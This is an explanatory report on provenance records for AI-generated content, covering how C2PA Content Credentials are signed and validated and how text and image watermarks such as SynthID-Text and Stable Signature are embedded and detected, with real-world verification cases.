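# Provenance Infrastructure for AI Outputs: Content Credentials, Watermarks and Model Cards as Assurance

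## What is provenance infrastructure, and what would make it an assurance?

Provenance infrastructure is the set of standards, software and documents that companies use to record the provenance of digital content, meaning what made it, when, and what has changed since. For AI output, the main records are signed metadata attached to a file, watermarks inside the content, and model cards, in which developers describe the systems behind the output. The European Union, China, South Korea and California have passed rules that call for machine-readable marks, visible labels or both, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). The infrastructure is meant to benefit downstream users: readers, journalists, platforms, buyers and developers who receive an output or build on a model that they did not make.

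Two pictures of Mitch McConnell, the senior US senator from Kentucky, show the problem such a user faces. In July 2026 McConnell had been out of public view for weeks after a fall. On July 7 an account on X posted an image that seemed to show him on life support. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, ran the image through OpenAI's verification tool, which found a watermark called SynthID and tied the image to OpenAI's generators. SynthID is Google's technology, but tools from OpenAI, the Korean company Kakao and others also use it, as Maldita.es' *SynthID* (2026) explains. Payne also noted tubes that connected to nothing and monitors with warped outlines, and found no matching news report.

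Five days later, McConnell's office released a real photograph of him sitting beside his wife and holding a newspaper. X users quickly claimed that it was AI-generated or from a hospital stay in 2023. McCullough (2026), in *No, Mitch McConnell photo is not AI or from 2023*, checked it with Google's and OpenAI's verification tools, and neither found a signal. This was weak evidence that the photo was real, because many generators embed no watermark that those tools can read. McCullough concluded that the photo was not fake because two forensics specialists saw no sign of AI in it, no earlier copy turned up online, and the newspaper matched that day's *Washington Post* sports page.

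### Where the records sit

Signed metadata is embedded in the file or linked to it. The usual form is the Content Credential, which follows an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its core is a manifest, a list of statements about the file. According to C2PA's explainer, these statements can cover when and where the content originated, which tools modified it, and whether AI was used. The software or device that writes the manifest adds a cryptographic signature, which makes later tampering detectable.

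A watermark sits in the content itself. The generator makes small changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice, and a detector, software built to look for that particular watermark, finds them. A watermark can hold only a little information, often just an identifier that leads to a fuller record elsewhere. (A visible logo or "AI-generated" notice is a label, not a watermark.) Detectors are easy to confuse with the many websites that guess from style or pixel statistics whether AI made something, but those sites are better called classifiers because they do not look for a planted signal.

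A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and stores in a database, without changing the file. Anyone with access to the database can later compute the code for another file and look for a match. Online platforms already use this method to recognise known illegal images. A match means only that the file is the same as, or close to, one registered earlier. What else a user learns depends on what the database's owner stored with the code.

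A model card describes a model, not a particular output. It covers the developer's intended uses for the model, the tests it went through and its shortcomings, and is usually published on the developer's website. The large laboratories publish longer versions called system cards. Model cards are written for people, while signed metadata and watermarks, together called marks, are meant for machines to read. A reader with a suspicious picture can use a model card only if they know which model made the picture.

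### Where the effort came from

Origin records for photographs are older than generative AI. Cameras have long written technical details into image files in a format called Exif, and press agencies have added captions and credits in another, IPTC. Neither format has a built-in signature, so anyone with ordinary software can rewrite the entries.

In 2019 Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with *The New York Times* and Twitter, to give photographs and other creative work a more reliable record of authorship and editing. Meanwhile, a research team at Microsoft prototyped a way to certify that a news report or video had not been tampered with before it reached its audience. The two efforts came together in 2021, when Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel, Arm and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA. Wikipedia's *Content Credentials* lists Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI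 and Sony among the current members.

All of this began as a way to vouch for real pictures. Image generators gave it a second job, that of disclosing synthetic ones. In July 2023 seven AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, pledged at the White House to develop watermarks or similar mechanisms so that users could tell when audio or visual content came from AI. They also pledged to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Google introduced SynthID the same year. Model cards have a separate ancestry: Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short standard documents to accompany a trained model. (Software security has its own relative, the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components.)

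The case for urgency rests more on documented misuse than on measurement. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe AI-generated content in scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but add that systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remains limited. Young and colleagues expect attention to return to provenance's original purpose of showing that something is real. They argue that this will matter more than showing that something is synthetic as most media becomes a mixture of captured and generated material.

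### Four claims that people run together

Someone who asks whether a picture is "real" may want to know any of four things:

1. This came from system X.
2. It has not changed since.
3. It is true.
4. The system that made it is safe for this use.

A hoax from January 2026 shows how much the first and third can differ. A Reddit user who claimed to be an engineer at a food delivery company wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld good orders from the most desperate. The post drew about 86,000 upvotes. Casey Newton, the journalist who tells the story in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, asked for proof and received a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical document. The document fooled him at first. He then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can check for SynthID. Gemini replied, "Most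 or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI."

That claim covered only the origin of one picture, not the document or the post. Only classifiers were available for the post's text, and they disagreed. In a test by *The Verge*, quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, five tools rated it likely AI-generated, two rated it human-written, and ChatGPT gave no definite answer. The badge also did not settle whether a delivery company scores its drivers in this way, because a real whistleblower could send a fake badge to stay anonymous. Other evidence discredited the allegations. A former engineer at a ride-sharing company pointed out mistakes in the document, the source vanished when Newton asked for a name, and both Uber and DoorDash denied the story. Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) gives DoorDash's response.

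The second claim is that nothing has changed since somebody signed the file. A valid Content Credential can show this even if the file was altered before it was signed. The claim can also fail for innocent reasons. McConnell's website showed his photograph cropped to a landscape shape, with most of the newspaper missing. Some X users mistook the crop for an older original, but it misled nobody about his condition.

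Provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true, accurate or factual, according to C2PA's explainer. US forces did seize the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026, but a widely shared picture of soldiers leading him from a plane was AI-made. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact established this partly from a SynthID watermark. The same week, Full Fact examined a 2024 video that people were sharing with false claims about the US strikes on Venezuela. Provenance information is like a notary's certificate, which confirms that a copy matches the original letter but not that the letter is true.

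For the fourth claim, imagine a pharmacist who receives a dosage leaflet translated by an AI system, with a valid credential naming the system. The pharmacist knows the leaflet's source but not how often that system gets a dose wrong. Finding that out requires testing the model, and whether the error rate is acceptable depends on the use, since a rate that is tolerable for restaurant menus could be dangerous for dosage leaflets.

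No mark can establish the last two claims, that the content is true and that the system is safe, however well the mark is engineered. Software writes a mark when it creates or edits a file, and at that point it has access to facts about its own work, such as which program is running, what operation it performed and when. The truth of the content depends on the world outside the file, and the safety of the system depends on later use by someone the software has no information about. A signer can add "this is accurate" to a manifest, but the signature would prove only that the signer made the statement. Young and colleagues likewise write that trust in the content depends on how far the user trusts the signer. Of the four records, only the model card addresses safety.

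### Four tests of assurance

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that the person relying on it can check. A record can be technically sound without giving anyone assurance. Whether it does depends on what exactly is claimed, who vouches for it, whether the user can check it, and whether it withstands deliberate attempts to make it fail. These factors may differ for each claim, so a record can give good assurance about origin and none about risk.

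The hallmark on a gold ring does well on all four. In Britain, an assay office independent of the jeweller tests the metal and marks the ring. The number 750 means that at least 750 parts per thousand of the metal are gold. It doesn't cover whether the diamond is genuine or whether the seller owns the ring. A buyer can look up the marks in a published chart or pay another laboratory to test the metal again. Counterfeiting a hallmark is a crime, and a new test will expose a counterfeit because a false mark doesn't change the metal.

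The wording of AI marks has itself caused problems. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who posted them denied. Google updated the tool after the investigation. Even when such a result is correct, the phrase covers both an invented scene and a retouched real photograph. Most readers would want to know which they were seeing, but Google has acknowledged that the presence of SynthID cannot distinguish between the two.

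Who vouches for a record depends on its type. Software that checks a Content Credential looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers, so the user relies on both the signer and whoever keeps the list. With a watermark, the company that supplies the generator often also runs the detector. Developers write the model cards for their own products. Even if all these parties are honest, their position differs from that of an assay office, which does not sell the jewellery it tests.

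Checking is harder still, because access to watermark detectors varies. Young and colleagues distinguish between private watermarks, which only a limited group can read, restricted ones, which trusted parties such as journalists can read under licence, and public ones. Even a public tool may give the user little to examine. According to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, the app looks for SynthID and then applies the model's "own reasoning", so its reply can mix a detector result with the model's opinion. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) relied on such a reply when it reported that the White House had posted a photograph of an arrested woman that had been doctored with Google's AI. The reporters had other grounds for thinking the image was altered, since her lawyer, who was at the scene, told them she had not been crying, and the White House openly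 called the picture a meme. But they depended on Google's tool for the claim that Google's AI was used, and their later account describes "a striking reversal" after the story ran.

The last question, about deliberate failure, separates assurance from record-keeping. Marks already get lost unintentionally. Some copies of the Maduro picture no longer triggered Google's SynthID notice, possibly because people had cropped, filtered or screenshotted them. A deliberate attacker has more options. Young and colleagues list attacks that remove a mark, overload the service that checks it, or plant a false one. The last group includes what they call reversal attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. The X users who disputed McConnell's real photograph pointed to blurry newsprint, the cropped version, and answers said to come from Google's AI search and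 the chatbot Grok. A forged watermark in a copy of the photograph would have given them a positive detector result too.

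## How do signed Content Credentials work, and what does a valid one prove?

Content Credentials combine three older tools of cryptography: hashes, digital signatures and certificates.

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file's bytes. SHA-256, one of the hash functions that C2PA permits, gives a code of 256 bits whether the file is a thumbnail or a film. If a single bit of the file changes, the code comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same code. (A fingerprint, by contrast, still matches after small changes.)

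A hash alone won't stop a forger, who can alter a picture and compute a new hash to go with it. A digital signature ties the hash to a signer, who keeps one key private and publishes the corresponding public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the data, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches that data and came from the holder of the private key.

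But a public key is only a long number, and anyone checking a signature needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a small file that links a public key to a name. A certificate authority, an organisation that vets applicants, signs it. That authority may have a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to an authority that the checking software already trusts. Replying to critics of this arrangement, C2PA (2025) points out that web browsers and signed PDFs have long depended on the same type of certificate.

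### From generator to signed file

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) uses a fictional company, Fabrikam, in several examples. Suppose that on March 15, 2026, at 14:30 UTC, someone asks Fabrikam's image generator for a picture of a flooded street.

The generator first writes a set of assertions, the individual statements in the manifest. One of them records that the software created the image, along with the time and the program's name and version. Its "digitalSourceType" field is set to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", a term from a vocabulary kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. The term means that a trained model made the whole image without using existing media as its main input. Other values cover photographs retouched by AI and composites with at least one AI-made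 element. A Content Credential can therefore distinguish a fully generated image from a retouched photograph, which SynthID cannot do.

Other assertions are optional. The generator can add the model's name, a web address identifying the model, and how closely a person guided the work. It can include the prompt and the random seed, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information. An editing tool can record which part of a picture it changed, such as the 415-by-390-pixel rectangle in one of C2PA's examples, from which AI removed a tree.

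Next the generator hashes the image and stores the result in an assertion that C2PA calls a hard binding. An ordinary manifest must have exactly one. The hash skips the part of the file where the manifest will go, because inserting the manifest would otherwise change the hash. The signer may exclude other parts too, such as old-style caption fields, and a checker then reports the extra exclusions.

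The generator then assembles the claim, a list of all the assertions with a hash of each one, and signs it with the private key. The picture's hash is in an assertion, the assertion's hash is in the claim, and the signature covers the claim, so a change at any level is detectable. The generator also attaches its certificate and can request a timestamp from an outside service, which certifies that the signature existed at that time. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which the generator embeds in the image file.

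The claim has two groups of assertions, "created" and "gathered". C2PA's explainer attributes only the created ones to the signer. Gathered assertions are statements that the software collected during the workflow. The signature protects them from later tampering, but the signer is not responsible for their content.

### What an edit adds

On April 1 a designer opens the picture in Fabrikam's editing program and brightens the sky by hand. This changes the pixels, so the hash from March no longer matches them. The editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash, a new signature and an entry for the human edit. It keeps the March manifest in the file as an "ingredient" of the new one. Someone who inspects the file can see that a model generated the picture in March and a person altered it in April.

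Before adding the ingredient, the editing program has to validate it and record the result. The edited file normally no longer contains the March pixels, so a later reader's software can check the signature on the March manifest but cannot recompute the March hash. The reader therefore has to rely on the editing program's record that the manifest belonged to this picture.

If the designer pastes in a second picture, its manifest also becomes an ingredient, and the history branches like a family tree. If a pasted element has no manifest, the checker reports its provenance as unknown, though the signer may add a statement that the element came from AI.

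These histories can have gaps. If the designer crops the picture in a program that ignores Content Credentials and then reopens it in one that supports them, the new manifest may not record the crop. According to C2PA's explainer, the new signer "implicitly attests to the crop action". Since version 2.3, C2PA's technical specification has recommended that each list of actions declare whether it is complete.

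Some gaps are deliberate, because a location or an exact time can endanger a source. The standard allows later software to delete such an assertion if the new claim records the deletion, but it forbids deleting the list of actions or the hard binding this way. Few tools handle these deletions well yet, so IPTC (2026) advises news publishers to strip all existing credentials before publication and sign again with only the information they are willing to vouch for, a practice it calls "clean slate stamping". The published file then has a valid credential but no earlier history, so a valid manifest that doesn't mention AI does not prove that AI wasn't used.

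### How software checks a credential

The specification lists the phases of validation in no particular order, but they make most sense in this one:

1. The checker finds the manifest. It looks inside the file first, then in places such as a link in the file's older metadata or a neighbouring file with the ending ".c2pa".
2. It tests the signature with the public key from the certificate, and compares each assertion with its hash in the claim.
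3. It follows the chain of certificates to see whether it ends at an authority on the checker's trust list. It also checks that the signer's certificate was in force at the time and, where it can, that the issuer had not revoked it.
4. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

The outcomes for the flooded street are below. The labels "Trusted", "Valid" and "No Content Credentials found" come from C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

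| What happened to the file | What the checker finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Signature, signer and hash all pass | Trusted |
| One pixel changed | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` | Invalid |
| Someone rewrote the AI entry in the manifest | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` | Invalid |
| An unknown signer made the credential | `signingCredential.untrusted` | Valid, but not Trusted |
| The manifest is gone | Nothing to check | No Content Credentials found |

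The check on the picture either passes or fails, and it fails in the same way whether someone altered one pixel, replaced a face, or re-saved the image at a lower quality that no viewer would notice. A failure also doesn't show whether the picture changed or was paired with the wrong manifest. C2PA's display rules say software should not show information from an invalid manifest, so a small, innocent change can leave the user without the whole record. Software that does show the information must warn the user and must not attribute it to the signer.

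A "Valid" result doesn't prove who signed a file, because anyone can make a certificate with any name on it, and a credential signed with that certificate will be cryptographically intact. The specification classes an untrusted signer as a failure, but the guidance for the public calls the file "Valid". A user who wants to know where a file came from needs the "Trusted" result, or a separate reason to accept the signer's certificate.

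A credential can also fail because its certificate has expired. Without a trusted time-stamp, the checker has to judge the certificate by today's date, so the credential on an unaltered file may become invalid a few years after signing. With a time-stamp, the checker uses the date of signing instead. A checker may also miss that a certificate has been revoked, because C2PA makes it optional to ask the issuer online. That query can reveal to an observer which file the user is looking at.

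### The trust list and the Conformance Program

The C2PA Trust List contains certificate authorities, not the signers themselves. Those authorities issue certificates to the hardware and software that sign. C2PA introduced the list in January 2024 with version 2.0 of the specification, and for a time maintained it internally and unofficially. It is now part of the C2PA Conformance Program.

C2PA's conformance program covers products that write credentials, products that check them, and certificate authorities. Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and supply evidence that they meet the program's requirements, and C2PA publishes the names of those that pass. The deployment guidance gives the launch date as June 4, 2025, although C2PA (2026) put it in "late 2025" when announcing version 2.3. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed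 interest, and there was a queue of applicants.

Before issuing a certificate under the program, the authority also examines the product's design and the security state of the particular installation, and records the resulting security level in the certificate. This level matters because a signature proves only that someone used the private key. Its worth depends on how well the product guards that key and protects the picture and assertions before signing. An attacker who copies the key out of a badly built camera app could sign anything in the app's name. The three results in C2PA's guidance for the public do not convey the security level, so a user who sees only "Trusted" would have to look at the certificate to learn how strong the protection was.

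C2PA describes a pass as an independent signal. It is independent of the company that sells the product, so it improves on the vendor's own claims, but it is less independent of the industry. C2PA's steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which put Content Credentials on their AI output.

Products outside the program can still write credentials, and their makers may declare for themselves that they follow the specification. C2PA warns that other software may not read these credentials reliably and suggests that buyers ask for a demonstration. A checker must use C2PA's list for the type of signing certificate that C2PA defines, but it may add other lists, and users may add signers they know personally. Two checkers that follow these rules can therefore give different results on whether the same file is "Trusted".

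### What a valid credential proves

A Content Credential that passes every check proves only that its signer vouched for the statements it contains about a specific set of bytes.

Since version 2.0, the core standard has treated the signer as a piece of hardware or software, and has left the identity of people and organisations to extensions. A propagandist and a news agency that use the same conforming editing software therefore both get a "Trusted" result. A publisher that wants to prove its identity can add a separate identity assertion, which it signs with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, but it checks only that they publish journalism, not whether that journalism is good or true.

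The statements are those in the "created" group, and signing them does not make them more accurate. If a photographer stages a robbery with two actors, a camera with Content Credentials will correctly sign the time, the camera model and the fact that a lens captured the scene, even though the robbery is fake. The credential for the flooded street accurately states that AI made it, but a person who posts it as news from Manila can leave that out of the caption, and few readers will open the manifest.

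How far to believe a statement depends on what the signer was in a position to know and what it had to gain. "Our model generated this" is about as credible as such statements get. The generator has direct access to that fact, and Fabrikam gains little by passing off a photograph as synthetic. "A camera captured this" is more tempting to fake. Anything a user typed in, such as a caption or a place name, is only as good as the user. (All this assumes that nobody has stolen the key or tricked the tool into signing a false credential.)

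A Content Credential covers the bytes of one particular file, except any sections the signer excluded. A screenshot of the flooded street image looks the same but is a different file with no credential attached, and the original credential can be recovered only if a watermark or fingerprint links the screenshot to a stored copy of the manifest.

C2PA's own documents differ on how to treat a file with no credential. The deployment guidance recommends caution. The explainer answers the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" with "Maybe", and says that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has one. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be a warning sign in itself. The explainer's answer best fits the situation in 2026. With only 54 products through the program by May, many legitimate cameras and editors write no credential that a checker would trust,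 and platforms often strip the ones that exist. IPTC also says that the software that reads credentials does not examine the picture for signs of AI, so it has nothing to report if nobody attached a credential.

### Recent versions, and why text is harder

Version 2.3 of the specification, dated December 2025, extended Content Credentials to live video and plain text. It also allowed software to record which version of the standard it followed and which trust list it used to check an ingredient. In July 2026, Content Credentials for live video were still limited to demonstrations, and IPTC knew of no system in regular use.

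By then version 2.4 was current. It includes a dedicated AI-disclosure assertion, which records details about the model and the degree of human involvement. This assertion is probably new in 2.4, since the list of changes for 2.3 does not mention it. Only the type of model is mandatory. A company may leave out the model's name, which a reader needs to look up the right model card. C2PA also plans to add ML-DSA, a family of signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, once common cryptographic software supports it.

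Plain text fits the whole scheme badly. An image file has room for a manifest beside the pixels, and people usually pass the file on as a unit. The same is true of PDF and Office documents, which C2PA supports. A .txt file contains nothing but its characters. One solution is to keep the manifest somewhere else, and C2PA's implementation guidance describes online repositories for formats like this. Version 2.3 added another, a wrapper that places the manifest within the text. (The same version still names the .txt file as a case where embedding may be technically impossible.)

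The wrapper can work for someone who receives the complete, unaltered text, but people seldom share a chatbot's answer that way. A student who copies one paragraph out of four may leave the wrapper behind, so the copy has no credential. If she copies everything and deletes a sentence, the hash no longer matches. If she pastes two signed answers into one essay, the checker finds two wrappers and reports an error. Retyping the text removes the credential. For short answers, the manifest with its certificates can easily be longer than the text it describes.

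A repository does not help verify the pasted paragraph either. The checker cannot use the hash of one paragraph to find a manifest that contains the hash of all four paragraphs together. Finding the manifest would require a signal in the words themselves that survives copying.

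## How do invisible watermarks work, and when can they be detected?

A language model's text can carry an invisible watermark because its words are chosen partly at random. The model produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a probability of coming next. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", after which "overcast" and "grey" are likely and "sugary" is unlikely. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A text watermark changes how the software makes this draw so that the choices follow a pattern a detector can recognise.

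### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the scheme that is easiest to follow. Before the model picks each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but the same previous token always produces the same lists. A detector with the splitting rule can therefore rebuild the lists from the text without running the model.

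In the strict version of the scheme, the software never picks a red token. This damages the text when the only suitable word is red, as "Obama" may be after "Barack". The softer version adds a bonus to every green token's score before converting the scores to probabilities. Kirchenbauer and colleagues analysed a bonus of 2 and lists of equal size in most detail. With these settings, the software picks a green token 88 percent of the time, instead of 50, when all tokens are equally likely. But if "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99 percent before the bonus, the software still picks it at least 93 percent of the time.

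To find the mark, the detector counts green tokens and compares the count with what chance would give:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens in the passage, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the expected number. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

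If γ is 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, give or take 7. If the detector counts 130, z is about 4.2, a score that unmarked text would reach about once in 100,000 passages. A passage of 40 tokens with 26 green ones has the same green share, 65 percent, but z is only about 1.9, and unmarked text scores that high about 3 times in 100. A teacher who used this score as the cutoff for 100 honest answers of that length would wrongly accuse about three students on average.

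For a given green share, z grows with the square root of the length, so a passage must be four times as long to double its score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which unmarked text passes about 3 times in 100,000. The length needed to reach that threshold depends heavily on how strong the pattern is:

| Green tokens in the passage | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
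| 80% | 45 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

A lower threshold would catch shorter passages but raise more false alarms. (The EU's rules on marking AI text make an exception for very short text, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society.)

In practice the pattern can be fairly strong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a small open model continue about 500 news articles for 200 tokens each. The continuations averaged about 160 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of the continuations. Most of those it missed were passages where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised text. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, gives a single example about a turtle. The marked passage had 72 green tokens out of 100 and scored 4.4, while an unmarked one had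 51 out of 91 and scored 1.15.

The formula treats each token as an independent coin toss, but repetition can make this assumption false. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that uses the full name fifty times will contain fifty green tokens that all result from one toss. The detector can correct for this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

### Changing only the source of randomness

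The green list makes some words more likely than they would otherwise be, which can affect the quality of the text. A second family of schemes leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random numbers used to pick each word. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described the idea in a November 2022 lecture.

In this scheme, the random numbers come from a cryptographic function with a secret key. They look random to everyone else, but whoever holds the key can recompute them from the text. Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* explains that if several tokens are equally likely, the software can pick the one with the highest number. When the probabilities differ, it picks the token with the highest value of r^(1/p), where r is the token's number, between 0 and 1, and p is its probability. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*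 calls this the Gumbel Softmax Scheme. Over many contexts, a token with a probability of 40 percent is chosen 40 percent of the time, as in an ordinary draw. But the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, so a detector with the key can add up the numbers in a passage and find that the total is unusually large.

An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, built a prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. Aaronson also considered a simpler alternative, in which OpenAI would store everything its models wrote and search it later. He objected that answering a query might reveal how other people had used the model. A match would also mean little for text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

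SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, belongs to the same family but picks the token by a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with three rounds:

1. The software hashes the last four tokens together with a secret key.
2. From the result, it gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
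3. It draws eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
4. It pairs the candidates at random, and in each pair the one with the higher score for that round goes through. A random choice settles ties.
5. The winners meet in the next round, under that round's scores, until one token is left. That token joins the text.

Suppose the eight candidates after "cold and" are "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "windy" once. The tournament might go like this:

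| Round | Pairs | Word that scores 1 | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | overcast/grey, overcast/overcast, grey/windy, overcast/grey | grey | grey, overcast, grey, grey |
| 2 | grey/overcast, grey/grey | overcast | overcast, grey |
| 3 | overcast/grey | grey | grey |

"Grey" wins with scores of 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. For unmarked text the average should be close to 0.5, because the writer chose the words without regard to the scores. The detector recomputes the scores for every token in a passage and checks whether their average is too high to be chance. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which give more evidence per token, although each extra round adds less than the one before.

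With two candidates in each match, the tournament doesn't change a token's probability on average. The scores favour "grey" after some sets of four tokens and "overcast" after others, and the effects balance out. Matches with more than two candidates make the watermark stronger but distort the probabilities. The software can skip the watermark when the same four tokens come up again in a response, because reusing the scores could make the text repeat itself.

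Google tested whether watermarking affects quality with about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 percent, well within what chance would produce. Such ratings are a crude measure of quality, but a controlled comparison on 3,000 questions also found no difference. The watermark did make a model's answers to the same question less varied.

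The published detection results for SynthID-Text are harder to apply to individual accusations. Dathathri and colleagues compared schemes at a false positive rate of 1 percent, hundreds of times higher than the rate at z = 4. At 1 percent, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100. The detector can return no verdict on doubtful passages, which lowers the error rate on the rest but leaves some users without an answer.

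### Why facts, code and corrections carry little signal

All these schemes need the model to have more than one plausible next token. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only correct continuation is "Mathematica". All eight candidates in SynthID-Text's tournament would then be "Mathematica", which would win whatever its scores were, so the token would give the detector no evidence of a watermark.

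Researchers measure this freedom of choice as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probabilities over many tokens and low when one token dominates. Code often has low entropy because the start of a standard loop nearly fixes the rest, and a wrong symbol can break the program. Comments leave more freedom, so they can carry more of the watermark. Predictable text would be hard to attribute even with a better detector, because a person and a model would often write the same words.

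Entropy, the uncertainty in the choice of the next token, also depends on the model. According to Dathathri and colleagues, it tends to be lower in larger or more advanced models, and training on human feedback can reduce it further. Detecting the same watermark may therefore require longer passages as models improve.

Developers can also change the entropy through three common settings. A low temperature concentrates the probabilities on the most likely tokens. Top-k limits the draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen probability. If the settings leave only one candidate, a scheme that works by changing the random numbers can't affect which token is chosen.

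Another reason light proofreading leaves little signal is that the person chose most of the words. Suppose a student writes an essay of 400 tokens and a model with a green-list watermark changes 20 of them. About half of the other 380 will be green by chance. Even if all 20 corrections are green, the total is about 210 out of 400, and z is only 1. In a translation, however, the model chooses every word, so the text can carry a full watermark even though a person wrote the original.

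### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models on August 14, 2026, to comply with the EU's AI Act. It is a version of SynthID-Text that uses Anthropic's own key. It adds no hidden characters to the text and contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to Europe.

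The announcement concerned future models, with older ones to follow. By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Output from Claude's apps, coding tool and API carries the watermark. For nearly all the listed models, so does output that customers get through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

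Six older models are an exception: Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Their output may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a likely reason, for at least some settings, is that they reduce randomness. Someone who receives the text usually can't tell which settings the developer used.

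Most people can't check for the watermark because the detector is in private preview. It is open to eligible regulators, law enforcement agencies, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Some companies that must check their own Claude output under the AI Act also have access. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. Anyone can use its free checker for Content Credentials, but that tool works on files, not pasted text.

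Those who do get access learn how likely it is that Claude was involved in the text, but not who wrote it. Anthropic warns that very short passages give no reliable signal, but neither of its two explanations gives a minimum length, a detection rate or a false positive rate. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how much weight to give a positive result. Anthropic reports that the watermark did not affect quality in its internal tests, but the detailed public evidence on this comes from Google's tests of its own models.

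### Images and audio

Software can watermark a picture by slightly altering its millions of pixel values. Google's SynthID-Image adds its mark after the generator has finished the picture. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that checks for it.

The encoder and decoder are trained together. The encoder marks a picture, and software then crops, compresses, rotates or otherwise alters it. The decoder classifies altered pictures, some marked and some not, as marked or unmarked, and both networks are adjusted to reduce its errors. Training also limits how much the encoder can visibly change the picture. Over many rounds, this produces a faint pattern that survives the alterations, without anyone designing it by hand.

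Google built the system to survive 30 everyday edits, including crops, flips, small rotations, compression, noise, photo filters and added text or logos. Resistance to deliberate attacks has to be tested separately. By October 2025, the system had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. The version Google offers to partners can also hold a 136-bit message, which could identify the customer or model that produced the image.

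A watermark is harder to hide when it is stronger or carries a longer message. Logos, pixel art, black-and-white images and pictures of nearly uniform colour are also difficult to mark invisibly, just as text is harder to watermark when there are fewer choices of words. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked, so a picture may lack a watermark only because it was too plain.

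Adding the watermark at the end lets Google use one system for all its current and future generators. But this works poorly for models that anyone can download. In the published code for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, a user could turn off the watermark by disabling one line. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds the watermark into the generator itself.

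Many image generators first create a compressed version of a picture, which a final stage turns into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues built the watermark into that final stage, so there is no separate watermarking step to switch off. They trained one network to add marks and another to read them, then kept only the reading network. They chose a 48-bit signature and adjusted the final stage until the reading network found that signature in every picture the generator made. The adjustment took about a minute on one graphics processor. They designed the mark to survive cropping, brightness changes and JPEG compression, and it was often detectable even in a crop that kept a tenth of the picture.

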